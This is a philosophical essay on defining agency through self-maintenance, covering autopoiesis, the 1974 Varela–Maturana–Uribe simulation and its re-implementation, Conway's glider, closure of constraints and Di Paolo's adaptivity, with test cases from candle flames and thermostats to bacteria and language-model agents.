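# Defining agency by self-maintenance, and describing agents we know little about

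## What a minimal definition of agency has to do

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. Philosophers of action have mostly had humans in mind, and they usually tie action to intention. On their account, a person acts when she does something for a reason, because of what she believes and wants. Biologists, roboticists and economists apply the word "agent" much more widely, to cells, machines and companies. They disagree about which of these are agents and what evidence would settle the question.

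Some definitions of agency start from self-maintenance, which means that a system's own activity contributes to the conditions it needs to continue existing. A living cell maintains itself, but a stone does not. If self-maintenance is what makes something an agent, a single definition might cover bacteria, people, machines and any life on other planets without mentioning beliefs or brains. The idea owes much to the theory of autopoiesis, which treats living things as systems that produce their own parts. A separate proposal is to describe agents nobody has met by listing what is unknown about them, and in what way it is unknown, rather than guessing at their features. The two proposals belong together because a minimal definition establishes what one may assume about an unfamiliar agent, and a list of unknowns identifies what one should not assume.

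It helps to begin with a description so weak that hardly anyone would dispute it. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, went through the definitions then current in robotics and cognitive science and looked for what they had in common. They came out with "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms", inside a particular environment. So there has to be a system that one can tell apart from its surroundings, it has to do something there that counts as its own doing, and there has to be a norm, meaning a standard by which what it does can succeed or fail. (For simple cases they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably.)

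This is a provisional account of an agent but not yet a definition, because nobody has explained "by itself" or said whose norms these are. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, repeat the description but replace "certain" with "its own", which is enough to rule out any machine whose standards all come from its designer. Barandiaran and his co-authors treat the description as a list of things still to explain. They ultimately want a "generative" definition, a description of a kind of organisation from which individuality, action and norms would all follow.

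### Older definitions and the words they lean on

The best-known definition in artificial intelligence comes from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first published in 1995. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts that produce its output. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, showed how little this excludes. If the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, and if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, then every computer program is an agent, including one that prints a payroll. The definition allows this because it doesn't explain what "perceive" and "act" mean.

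Pattie Maes, a pioneer of software agents at MIT, added goals to the definition. In 1994 she defined an agent as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment". In 1995 she wrote that agents realise "goals or tasks for which they are designed". The goals in the first definition might be the system's own, but those in the second clearly come from its designer, and the word "goal" covers both. Franklin and Graesser were not sure that even the later definition excluded the payroll program.

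Their own proposal is more careful. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is within an environment and part of it, and that senses that environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own ...", in a way that affects what it senses later. The payroll program no longer qualifies, because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then lies dormant until someone calls it. A spell checker that waits for a command is excluded for the same reasons, though one that watches the typing and corrects as it goes might well qualify.

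The phrase "its own agenda" is the weak part of Franklin and Graesser's definition. They let an agenda consist either of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals designed in by another agent. A household thermostat therefore has an agenda, which is the temperature somebody set, and they accept it as an agent, along with the bacterium. They acknowledge that this is odd ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"). But if a temperature setting is enough to give a device its own agenda, the word "own" adds very little to the definition.

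Barandiaran and colleagues' general complaint is that such definitions are incomplete because they rely on other terms that nobody has defined. They also suspect that the definitions are circular, since understanding what an action is and understanding what an agent is are parallel tasks, and neither answer can be assumed in order to reach the other.

### What "minimal" means

The word "minimal" can describe a definition or an agent. A minimal definition has the fewest conditions that still separate agents from everything else. Franklin and Graesser compare their definition with the way mathematicians work. A topologist first defines a space in general, then adds a property to pick out a narrower class and proves theorems about that class. One could likewise define an agent with as few conditions as possible, then add learning, planning or language to pick out particular kinds.

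A minimal agent is the simplest thing that satisfies the definition. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), the philosopher of biology Moreno distinguishes two easily confused versions of this idea. The simplest agent "as-we-know-it" is the simplest among the systems people have come across. The simplest agent "as-it-should-be" has the least organisation and the simplest materials that could produce an agent at all, whether in a laboratory or in a hypothetical origin of life.

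The simplest agent we know of may differ a good deal from the simplest possible agent. A bacterium is a strong candidate for the first, but it evolved over a very long time and has machinery that a first agent could have done without. This is partly why researchers on the origin of life study protocells, which are bare chemical networks inside a membrane. For aliens and machines, the simplest possible agent is the one that matters, because we cannot tell from a survey of earthly organisms which of their shared features agency requires and which they merely inherited. Moreno calls the search for it the more radical of the two, but argues that nobody can complete it without studying how living things came to be agents, since biology supplies both the puzzling borderline cases and the lessons for building artificial agents. That is good advice about where to look for evidence, but it leaves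 open whether the finished definition should mention biology.

### Three demands

A definition of agency meant for humans, machines and aliens must not specify what an agent is made of, depend on what an observer finds convenient, or count everything as an agent.

A definition of agency that required DNA, a lipid membrane or neurons would exclude, by wording alone, any alien or machine that lacked them. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define agents by their organisation. The interdependent processes that make up an agent may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and the agent need not be alive. The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein think it is a mistake to separate organisation from material. A hammer can be made from various materials, and software does not depend on any particular hardware, but they argue that an organism's functions cannot be detached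 from the proteins and membranes that carry them out. They infer that agency is also inseparable from its natural substrate, and that only cells are capable of minimal agency.

The premise holds for every organism anyone has examined, but that does not rule out other materials supporting the same organisation. The two biologists write only that the material character of life "suggests" their conclusion. They may be right, and a definition that names no material allows for that, since cells could turn out to be the only things that satisfy it. If the definition named carbon chemistry, we could never use it to discover that they were wrong.

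The demand about observers is harder to meet. In an example from *Defining Agency*, a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. No process holds these objects together as a workplace or separates them from the rest of the office. If agents were individuals only in this sense, each would need an observer to draw its boundary. That observer is presumably an agent too, so it would need another observer, and so on without end.

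Others accept that agency depends on the observer and build their accounts on that. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats agency as a modelling choice, in which people call something an agent when doing so compresses its behaviour into a description that predicts well. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism without a nervous system that finds the shortest route through a maze to food. Control theorists see a feedback system with minimal agency. Developmental biologists see clearly goal-directed behaviour, while cognitive scientists would mostly deny that the mould is an agent, since it has no working memory or representation of a goal. On Hallgren's view, none of them is simply wrong, because each model predicts something the others do not.

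This is a form of frame dependence, the claim that whether a system counts as an agent varies with the observer's choice of boundary, variables and goals. The regress of observers is a weaker objection to it than it may seem, because a person can use a model without first explaining the modeller. But Hallgren's approach gives little help to anyone who wants to know how agents first arose, or whether a strange object is an agent regardless of who is asking. Those questions motivate the demand for a definition that doesn't depend on the observer, though such a definition may not be possible.

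Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is "no doubt" too large to be useful without further requirements. A definition can also be too narrow, and one that requires language or deliberate planning excludes most animals. Barandiaran and colleagues try to avoid both problems by checking their conditions against how scientists and ordinary speakers use words such as "action". This works tolerably well for birds and people, but usage is a much weaker guide to things that nobody has a settled way of describing.

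At the end of their paper, they describe what an ideal definition would do. An investigator given a physical system, or a mathematical model whose variables carry no hint of what they stand for, should be able to apply the definition almost mechanically to find the line between system and environment, work out the norms and decide whether the system is operating as an agent. They admit their own definition is incomplete.

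### Open systems, feedback and homeostasis

These arguments often use ideas from physics and engineering. An open system exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. A system is at equilibrium when its temperature has evened out, its chemical reactions balance, and no further net change will occur. A stone can last for millions of years close to equilibrium without doing anything, but a cell lasts only while it is far from equilibrium, with food and energy flowing in and waste and heat flowing out. If that flow stops for long enough, the cell falls apart.

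Systems of this kind can store energy and release it on a slight cue. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives the example of a whispered word, carrying about 10⁻⁹ joules of sound energy, that sets millions of people moving towards another country. Moving the same people by pushing them would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. This difference alone cannot identify an agent, since a spark in a dry forest also releases far more energy than it carries.

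Feedback occurs when the effects of a process return to influence that same process. Negative feedback counteracts a deviation and positive feedback amplifies it. Hallgren writes the control theorist's model of the slime mould as an equation for each segment *i* of its network of tubes:

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density of living material in the segment and ρᵢ* is its set point, a target that depends on the nutrients available. The α term moves the density back towards the target, faster the further away it is. The β term, which sums over the neighbouring segments *j*, lets material spread between them. The model includes no memory or plan, and on the control theorist's account it can explain the mould's progress through the maze without them.

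However, an equation of this form does not show that a system has a goal. A cup of tea cools at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, so the α term also describes the tea, with room temperature in place of the set point. Few people would conclude that the tea is trying to reach room temperature. If the mould differs from the tea, it must differ in what produces the target and what depends on reaching it, neither of which the equation describes.

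Homeostasis is regulation that keeps some internal quantity of an organism, such as blood sugar or body temperature, within the limits the organism needs. Engineers and physiologists can describe it with the same mathematics as a thermostat, and Franklin and Graesser mention a classification that puts the two in one class, as regulators that react to each input without planning or learning. But a person dies if their temperature strays far enough from 37°C, while a cold house does not harm a thermostat. Theorists of self-maintenance rely heavily on this difference, and they use "viability" to mean the range of states in which a system can go on existing.

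### Seven test cases

Any proposed definition has to return some answer about each of the following systems, and each makes trouble in its own way.

- A candle flame is an open system far from equilibrium, and its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Unlike an organism, as Soto and Sonnenschein note, a flame can arise spontaneously, with no parent flame.
- A thermostat senses, acts and changes what it will sense next. Its target comes from the householder.
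- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims towards food by chemotaxis, which means adjusting its movement as the concentration of a chemical changes. According to Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, self-construction and activity in the environment are, in the most basic living systems, two aspects of one organisation.
- A mobile robot may be no more than a Khepera, a small wheeled laboratory machine, finding its way around an arena. It moves about much as an insect does, but other people built its body and maintain it. Some robots raise a puzzle about counting as well. Franklin and Graesser describe one, Herbert, whose control layers each satisfy their definition, so that the machine is at once an agent and a collection of agents.
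- A business firm can outlive all its founders and replace every employee, and it can fail. Its activity consists of what its members do, and philosophers disagree about whether a group ever acts over and above the people in it.
- A language-model agent is a program trained on text to produce likely continuations, which engineers connect to tools such as a web browser and run in a loop, so that the result of each step feeds the next. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within objectives that someone programmed in advance. Hallgren's complaint is that people apply the word "agent" to language models without clear foundations for what it means.
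- An artefact of unknown origin is an object whose maker, purpose and working parts are all a mystery. Investigators can record how it changes and how it responds to them, but they do not know what their measurements stand for. It comes closest to the ideal test in *Defining Agency*, and it is the case where ordinary usage gives the least help.

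## Autopoiesis: systems that produce their own parts

In the 1960s the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana taught medical students in Santiago, who kept asking him what all living things have had in common since life began. He could list features such as reproduction, heredity and growth, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was, which was the students' question. He eventually answered that a living thing is a system that produces itself. He called this "autopoiesis", from the Greek words for "self" and "making", and developed the idea with Francisco Varela in an essay published in Chile in 1972. English readers know it from Maturana and Varela (1980), *Autopoiesis and Cognition*.

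The two biologists claim that autopoiesis is necessary and sufficient for a physical system to be alive. They did not offer this as an account of agency. The concept is useful to theorists of agency partly because an autopoietic system makes its own boundary, so no observer has to draw one.

### The definition, applied to a cell

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. (By "machine" they mean any system whose workings one can explain through the relations among its parts, without a special life force.) The components have to meet two conditions:

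1. Through their interactions, they continuously regenerate the network of processes that produced them.
2. They make the network a concrete unity in the space where they exist, by fixing where it begins and ends.

A living cell meets the first condition because its molecules help make one another. DNA specifies the cell's proteins. Many of these are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make more proteins, nucleic acids, fats and sugars. Small molecules from the same reactions alter the speed of other reactions. Maturana and Varela warn that specifying, building and regulating all go on throughout the cell, so it is an observer's simplification to assign the first to nucleic acids, the second to proteins and the third to small molecules.

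The second condition concerns the membrane, a sheet that fats and proteins from the network form around it. The membrane keeps the other molecules close enough together to react, so the reactions inside depend on the membrane they produce.

This condition excludes autocatalysis, in which the product of a reaction speeds up the reaction that makes it. An autocatalytic mixture in a flask makes more of itself, but it is bounded by a flask it did not make. McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, sums up autopoiesis as roughly "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". He tentatively suggests that an autopoietic network should be able to stay separate from another network organised in the same way. Adjacent cells can do this, but identical autocatalytic mixtures merge when poured into one flask.

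Autopoiesis is also a kind of homeostasis, but what the system holds steady is its own organisation, while its molecules come and go.

### Organisation, structure and machines that make other things

Maturana and Varela use "organisation" for the relations among components that make something the kind of system it is. "Structure" means the actual components of one particular system, with all their properties and the actual relations between them. A tadpole that grows into a frog changes its structure enormously, yet its organisation stays autopoietic throughout. If the organisation goes, the system no longer exists as that kind of thing, and what remains is a dead frog. (Maturana later admitted that the original essay did not keep the two terms strictly apart.)

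Many different structures can realise one organisation, so the definition need not mention carbon or DNA. Soto and Sonnenschein reject this assumption when they tie agency to the materials of the cell. Maturana and Varela expected many kinds of autopoietic system, and said that these need not all be built from the nucleic acids and proteins of life on Earth.

An allopoietic machine produces something different from itself. A car's interlocking processes turn fuel into motion, while its parts come from a factory that does not depend on the car running. A thermostat is allopoietic for the same reason. A crystal is not autopoietic either, but for a different reason. It is defined by how its parts are arranged in space, not by a process that keeps producing them.

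One can treat an autopoietic system as if it were allopoietic. A brewer may think of yeast as a device that takes in sugar and puts out alcohol, though the yeast is still autopoietic. Maturana and Varela allow such descriptions but insist that inputs and outputs belong to the description, not to the system. On their account, outside events can only perturb a living system, which means they trigger changes whose form depends on the system's own structure. This view differs greatly from that of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which starts from sensors and effectors.

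The business firm is harder to classify. It may train its employees, but it does not produce them the way a cell produces enzymes. Maturana and Varela could not agree whether human societies are biological systems in their own right, and left the question out of their essay.

### The 1974 model

In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) described building artificial living things as a way to test competing claims about what life is. He had tried this earlier in *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974), which presented a computer simulation of what they took to be a minimal autopoietic system.

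The simulated world is a flat grid of squares. A square can hold a particle of substrate (S), which is the raw material, a catalyst (K) or a link (L), or it can be an empty hole. Particles move at random between neighbouring squares. Battle, who built a later version of the model, sets out its three reactions:

- **Production:** K + 2S → K + L. A catalyst beside two substrate particles turns them into one link. The catalyst survives, and one of the two squares becomes a hole.
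- **Bonding:** L + L → L–L. Neighbouring links join into chains. A link can bond with two others at most, so a chain can bend round and close into a ring.
- **Decay:** L → 2S. Any link may fall apart at random into two substrate particles, whether or not it belongs to a chain.

Suppose the grid starts with one catalyst surrounded by substrate. Links form only near the catalyst. Some of them bond into short chains, and if decay does not break these up first, a chain may eventually close into a ring around the catalyst, which is the model's membrane. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and free links cannot, so substrate keeps reaching the catalyst and the links it makes accumulate inside.

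Eventually a link in the membrane decays and leaves a gap. A free link inside may drift into the gap and bond with the two loose ends, which closes the ring again. If the catalyst slips out or more links decay before this happens, the enclosure may be lost.

No part of the program detects the damage. The catalyst makes links at the same rate whether the membrane is whole or broken, and when a gap opens, a spare link drifting nearby repairs it. The membrane lasts because the system makes more links than the membrane needs.

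### What the re-implementation found

More than twenty years later, Barry McMullin set out to reprogram the model. In *Rediscovering Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin and Varela (1997) reported that the published rules were not enough. The 1974 paper had left out an interaction in the original program, which they called chain-based bond inhibition. They found it only by examining unpublished source code from an early version of the model. In *Computational Autopoiesis*, McMullin (1997) describes that code, written in FORTRAN IV, and other significant discrepancies between it and the 1974 paper.

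The missing rule stops free links from bonding when they are close to an existing chain. Without it, the spare links inside the membrane bond into chains, so they can no longer drift into a gap, and the first serious break goes unrepaired. With the rule restored, McMullin and Varela saw autopoietic organisation arise spontaneously and persist.

The result held, but readers could not reproduce it from the 1974 paper. The episode also shows that production, bonding and decay are not enough for a self-repairing boundary, because something must also keep the repair material unbonded.

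McMullin later doubted whether the model was autopoietic. A blog post, *keywords spatial, autopoiesis* (2002), quotes his view that even this system, which its makers designed as the exemplar, does not seem to have a properly autopoietic organisation. He could not tell whether autopoiesis is simply much harder to achieve than autocatalysis. One reason for doubt is that none of the three reactions makes a catalyst. The programmer supplies it, it never decays, and every link depends on it. Read strictly, the first condition requires the network to regenerate the processes that produce its components, and this network does not produce the catalyst those processes need.

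The simulation also leaves out energy. Its links form and decay without using any, whereas a real cell has to obtain energy or fall apart. Maturana and Varela left energy out of the definition on purpose, because they thought any physical system that realised the organisation would have to meet the energy requirements anyway. Critics have objected to this and similar omissions. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, reply that thermodynamics and the intrinsic instability of living things are mostly compatible with the theory, even where the original texts neglect them. That may be so, but compatibility is a weak requirement. Someone using the definition to decide what counts as self-maintaining would want to know whether maintenance has to use energy.

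### Purposeless systems that are said to know

Maturana and Varela reject statements like "the cell makes its membrane in order to stay alive" as explanations. They write that living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are "purposeless systems". In their view, purposes and functions come from an observer, who compares an earlier state with a later one and describes the first as being for the sake of the second. This description may help a listener picture the system, but it does not refer to any process that makes the system run.

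They say that an autopoietic system "subordinates" all its changes to maintaining its organisation. They mean that a system disintegrates if it undergoes a change incompatible with its organisation, so all the changes we see in a system that still exists are compatible ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that the system has a goal.

García-Valdecasas (*On the naturalisation of teleology*, 2021) objects to later attempts to derive purposes from autopoiesis, partly because autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis but no purposes. Maturana and Varela would dispute the comparison, since an autocatalytic reaction does not make its own container. But they would hardly dispute the conclusion, because by their own account adding a container gives the reaction a boundary but still no purpose.

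The theory also explains little about action. A bacterium that swims towards sugar changes what it will meet next, and Franklin and Graesser required an agent to have this kind of loop through its surroundings. Maturana and Varela assign any such loop to a larger machine that includes the environment, and all the feedback that defines the autopoietic system is internal to it. Their definition therefore provides a basis for an agent's individuality but does not require the agent to act on anything.

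They did claim that living systems are cognitive. Maturana came to this view from research on colour vision in pigeons. He and his colleagues could not match activity in the retina to the physical composition of the light, and made progress only when they related the activity to the colours that a person reports seeing. He concluded that the outside world triggers activity in the nervous system without determining what that activity will be, and that perception does not copy the outside world.

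The 1972 essay extends this to everything alive. It defines the "cognitive domain" of an autopoietic system as all the interactions that the system can enter without losing its identity. This definition doesn't require a brain, and it uses the word "cognitive" very broadly. A bacterium's cognitive domain includes detecting sugar, but also being knocked against a stone by a current, because the bacterium survives both interactions.

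### A glider as a test case

The whole cognitive domain of a cell is hard to map, but the task is much easier in a simpler world. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other squares turn off or stay off. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one square diagonally. At each step, two of the five squares turn off and two new ones turn on, so the glider soon consists of entirely different squares.

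Beer (2004), in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, examined the glider as a model of an autopoietic system. Beer treats Conway's rules as the physics of a small universe, and the turning on and off of neighbouring squares as a kind of chemistry. These events make other events possible at the next step, and for a glider these dependencies form a closed network. Beer counts the glider as both self-generating and self-bounding.

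Some encounters destroy the glider. A glider is heading down and to the right when it has a row of three "on" squares at the bottom, one directly above the right-hand end of the row, and one at the top in the middle column. If a lone "on" square touches the bottom right corner of this glider diagonally, four steps later there is a ring of seven squares and no glider. If the lone square is instead two squares above the top one, the lone square turns off at the next step and the glider continues as before.

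Because the rules are exact and a glider is small, a researcher can work through such encounters systematically. Beer set out to work through all of them in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. Beer and colleagues (2024) then derived the glider's "intrinsic viability constraint" from its network of processes, so the limits within which it can continue to exist follow from how it works and don't have to be stipulated. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, extends the approach to wider classes of simulated worlds. This is close to the ideal test that Barandiaran and colleagues described, although here the investigator knows all the laws in advance.

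The glider fits the definition of autopoiesis rather well. Maturana and Varela cannot object that it needs no food, because they left energy out of the definition. They can deny that it is alive, because they equate autopoiesis with life only in physical space. But a glider on an otherwise empty grid will travel in the same direction for ever, and it has no way to avoid an obstacle. If autopoiesis were enough for agency, the glider would be an agent. I doubt that many people would accept that, and it is more reasonable to require further conditions for agency.

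### Autopoiesis without cognition, and the reverse

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart argued in 2004 that autopoiesis and cognition do not always occur together. Bourgine (2010), summarising the position, calls a system cognitive if and only if what it senses triggers specific actions that keep it within a viability constraint. Surviving an encounter is no longer enough, because the system must also sense something and respond in a way that helps keep it going.

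The membrane in the 1974 model fails this test. Even if we overlook the missing catalyst and call the model autopoietic, nothing in it senses a gap or acts on one. In the other direction, consider a robot that registers a falling battery and drives to its charger. It seems to qualify as cognitive if a flat battery counts as a limit of its viability, though it makes none of its own parts. (Whether software could be autopoietic is a separate question, which comes up later with machines.)

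Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "cognition". If the word covers every interaction that a system survives, then all autopoietic systems are cognitive by definition, and Bourgine and Stewart have chosen a narrower meaning. But the narrower meaning is more useful for thinking about agency, because it distinguishes a bacterium that turns towards sugar from one that hits a stone. Bourgine also disagrees with Maturana and Varela about what characterises life. They had said that autopoiesis was sufficient, whereas he holds that it is insufficient and adds cognition as a further criterion.

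### All or nothing

Maturana and Varela insist that a system either is autopoietic or is not, with no intermediate systems on the way. A chemical network might need only one more reaction to become autopoietic, but on their view it is "intermediate" only in our description. Gliders, too, are either present or absent. When Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, followed how the number of gliders changes from random starting patterns, he explained it by their creation, persistence and destruction, without a category for partial gliders.

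This is a reasonable way to define a class of systems, but it is a poor basis for a norm. A well-fed bacterium and one that has almost run out of food are both still producing their components and membranes, so they are equally autopoietic. By this definition, the second bacterium stops being autopoietic only when it falls apart. Until then, we can't use the definition to say that the bacterium is doing badly, or that swimming towards sugar would be better for it than swimming away.

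Barrett describes the original framework as "purely proscriptive", meaning it rules out whatever would end the system and leaves everything else open. He finds it unclear whether Varela's later work with Andreas Weber, which did attribute purposes to living things, moved beyond this. A viability constraint does not help if it only separates existing from not existing, because all states in which the system exists still count the same. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, concluded that the theory also needed adaptivity, his term for an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to its conditions of viability before it violates them.

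## Degrees of self-maintenance, from a flame to a bacterium

A candle flame keeps itself burning, yet hardly anyone thinks it is an agent. The philosopher Mark Bickhard used the example to show how little "maintains itself" can mean. The flame vaporises its own wax and keeps the vapour hot enough to ignite, while the rising air carries off waste gases and draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls a system "self-maintenant" if, like the flame, it supplies several of the conditions it needs to continue.

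When the wax runs low, the flame keeps burning in the same way until it goes out. Bickhard contrasts this with a bacterium in water that contains sugar. *E. coli* alternates between runs, in which it swims roughly straight, and tumbles, which leave it facing in a nearly random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising and more often when it is falling, so runs towards higher concentrations last longer. The bacterium cannot steer, but over many runs it drifts towards the sugar. Bickhard calls it "recursively self-maintenant" because it preserves its ability to maintain itself by changing what it does when conditions change.

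The weaker condition admits flames and hurricanes. It excludes stones, which last without doing anything, and thermostats, which regulate a room's temperature but do nothing to maintain themselves. The stronger condition also excludes flames. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) objects to any account of agency that requires only persistence, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

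Bickhard's contrast describes what the two systems do, but not what kind of organisation makes the difference. It also omits that a bacterium builds the machinery it swims with, while a flame builds hardly anything.

### Energy and the structures that channel it

In *Investigations* (2000), the biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that an autonomous agent is a system that reproduces itself and performs at least one work cycle. A work cycle does physical work and returns the machinery to its starting state, so that it can run again. The textbook example is the Carnot engine, an idealised engine in which a gas takes up heat, expands against a piston, gives off heat and returns to its original volume. A cannon does work on the ball it fires, but it doesn't complete a work cycle, because somebody has to reload it before it can fire again.

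Kauffman took from the chemist Peter Atkins the idea that work is a constrained release of energy. Without a cylinder around it, hot gas expands in every direction and drives no piston. An engine's cylinder comes from a factory, but a cell has to do work to build the structures that let it get work out of energy. Kauffman called this circle a work–constraint cycle. In *Biological Organization*, Bich quotes Kauffman's description of such systems as capable of "acting on their own behalf".

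A flame can spread, which is reproduction in a loose sense, but it doesn't qualify as an agent because it doesn't use the energy it releases to build anything that channels the next release. A steam engine completes work cycles but neither builds nor reproduces itself. A bacterium completes work cycles, builds itself and reproduces, so it qualifies. The reproduction requirement is awkward because a mule is sterile but still looks for food. A mule's cells do divide, but that seems irrelevant to whether the mule acts.

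Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno left reproduction out of the minimal case. In 2004 they proposed "basic autonomy". A system has it if it constrains the energy and matter flowing through it so that the flow keeps constructing the system, and if it also controls its exchanges with its surroundings. Bich cites their work as part of a shift in the field from studying only the circle of production to also studying the energy needed to keep that circle going and the materials that can do it.

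The definition of autopoiesis left open whether self-maintenance has to use energy. On Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's account it does, which excludes the 1974 simulation and the glider. It also excludes a simple bubble of fat molecules, which can form by itself in water and last without doing any work. A protocell that could feed and repair itself but never divide would count.

### Closure of constraints

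Causes can also run in a circle in nonliving systems. Rain feeds rivers, rivers run to the sea, and seawater evaporates and falls again as rain. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that the theory of autopoiesis does not clearly distinguish a cell's circularity from this kind. Their answer depends on separating processes, in which things change or get used up, from the constraints that channel those processes.

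Take a process that turns A into B. On their definition, C is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ if two things are true:

1. The process produces B differently when C acts on it.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process, at that same time scale.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse. They carry it close to every cell, and their shape does not change in the process. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly when it binds to the reacting molecules, but returns to its original form by the end of the reaction.

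On this definition, a constraint passes no energy or matter to the process it constrains. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart fits this definition, even though it seems to give energy to the blood. They say the energy comes from chemicals in the muscle cells, which the heartbeat uses up. The heart's structure directs the release of that energy and is not used up by the beat.

Constraints do wear out over longer periods, and something has to replace them. One constraint depends on another when the second channels a process that makes or repairs the first. Closure of constraints is the case where the dependence comes full circle. Each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it. For what the two theorists call strict closure, it must also be impossible to split the set into two closed sets. ("Closed" refers only to these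 dependences, and the system still takes in food and gives off heat.)

A much simplified bacterium will serve as an example:

- **The enzymes that make membrane fats** depend on ribosomes, the molecular machines that string amino acids together into proteins.
- **The membrane** depends on those enzymes, because they channel the reactions that produce its fats.
- **The ribosomes** depend on the membrane, because it keeps their ingredients close enough together to assemble.

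If you follow the dependences from any of the three, you return to where you started, so the set is closed. Suppose a biologist has given this bacterium a gene for a fluorescent protein, which turns blue light into green. The ribosomes make the protein, but nothing in the cell depends on it, so it lies outside the closed set. If the bacterium lives in a gut, the gut wall is outside too, because although the wall holds food near the bacterium, the bacterium in this simplified picture does nothing to maintain the wall.

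Whether an enzyme counts as equipment or as a product depends on the time scale. An enzyme can complete a reaction in a small fraction of a second, and over that interval it is a fixed piece of equipment. It is a product over the many seconds that a ribosome needs to build it.

Closure needs some constraints that act faster than the processes producing them and some that act more slowly. Let *a* be the time scale on which a constraint acts and *p* the time scale of the process that makes it. In a single loop like this one, each constraint's *p* is the *a* of the constraint it depends on, so the differences *a* − *p* add up to zero round the loop, and if some are negative, others must be positive. The enzyme acts faster than ribosomes can build it, but the membrane has to hold steady for minutes while ribosomes assemble, and the reactions that produce it each take only a moment. It lasts because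 those reactions happen over and over. Montévil and Mossio give the example of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme in the human body that cells produce much faster than the bone it helps to mineralise can form.

The water cycle does not meet the definition, because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without acting as constraints on one another. The ground and the sun channel the cycle from outside. A river bed is a harder case, since it directs the water that carves it. But the definition requires at least two constraints, and a bed that only shapes itself is just one. It is less clear whether a river meets the definition when trees hold its banks in place and it waters the trees. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, concede that ecosystems and symbioses might realise closure, though they think closure is highly unlikely outside biology.

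A flame has a similar problem to the bare river bed. Its current of rising air arguably channels the supply of oxygen that keeps the current going, but the flame consumes the wick and the wax instead of maintaining them. Mossio and Bich say it is still controversial whether physical systems like this show some simpler form of self-determination. A virus is ruled out for a different reason, because it relies on its host's ribosomes to make its proteins and does not maintain those ribosomes. Soto and Sonnenschein similarly argue that viruses lack minimal agency because they have no organisation of their own that could generate behaviour.

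Montévil and Mossio consider a band of people in which some hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks rely on one another, but the hunters' contribution reaches the rest only through later steps such as cooking, and each person is already a closed system. The band therefore has closure in the loose sense but not the strict sense. The same is presumably true of many business firms, although a particular firm might bind its members together more tightly.

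In principle, a system either has closure or doesn't, and its boundary doesn't depend on an observer. But nobody has a complete list of a cell's constraints. Ribosomes make the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and that enzyme makes the RNA in ribosomes, so someone could mistake those two for a closed system on their own. Montévil and Mossio avoid this by attributing closure only to the largest closed set in the available description. This is sensible, but the boundary an investigator draws can then change as knowledge improves.

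They also say explicitly that closure does not define an organism. It doesn't define an agent either, because the three-part diagram doesn't require the bacterium to respond to a shortage of sugar, and a cell that only drifts through its food could satisfy it.

### Adaptivity

Di Paolo's 2005 paper supplied the missing response. His definition concerns a system whose state is inside the limits of viability but fairly near them. The system is heading for destruction if the distance from its state to the nearest limit is shrinking, and recovering if that distance is growing. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, tell these tendencies apart and act on the difference to slow or reverse a dangerous one before its state reaches the limit.

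An adaptive bacterium, unlike a merely autopoietic one, does different things depending on whether it is well fed or starving. The definition covers where the system's state is heading as well as where it is now, so a system may need to respond before anything has gone wrong. The response can also be internal, with no movement. For example, Bich describes how organisms can make different enzymes depending on which food is available.

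The 1974 simulation and the glider both fail this condition, since neither can detect a threat and respond to it. A protocell might have closure without being adaptive, and it would then survive only while its surroundings suited it.

The swimming bacterium seems to pass easily, since it compares the current concentration with that of a moment earlier and adjusts its tumbling to the difference. But *E. coli* also swims towards some substances it never takes in, and certain amino acids with little food value attract it more strongly than any sugar. So its receptors detect a chemical trend that often, but not always, goes with getting further from starvation.

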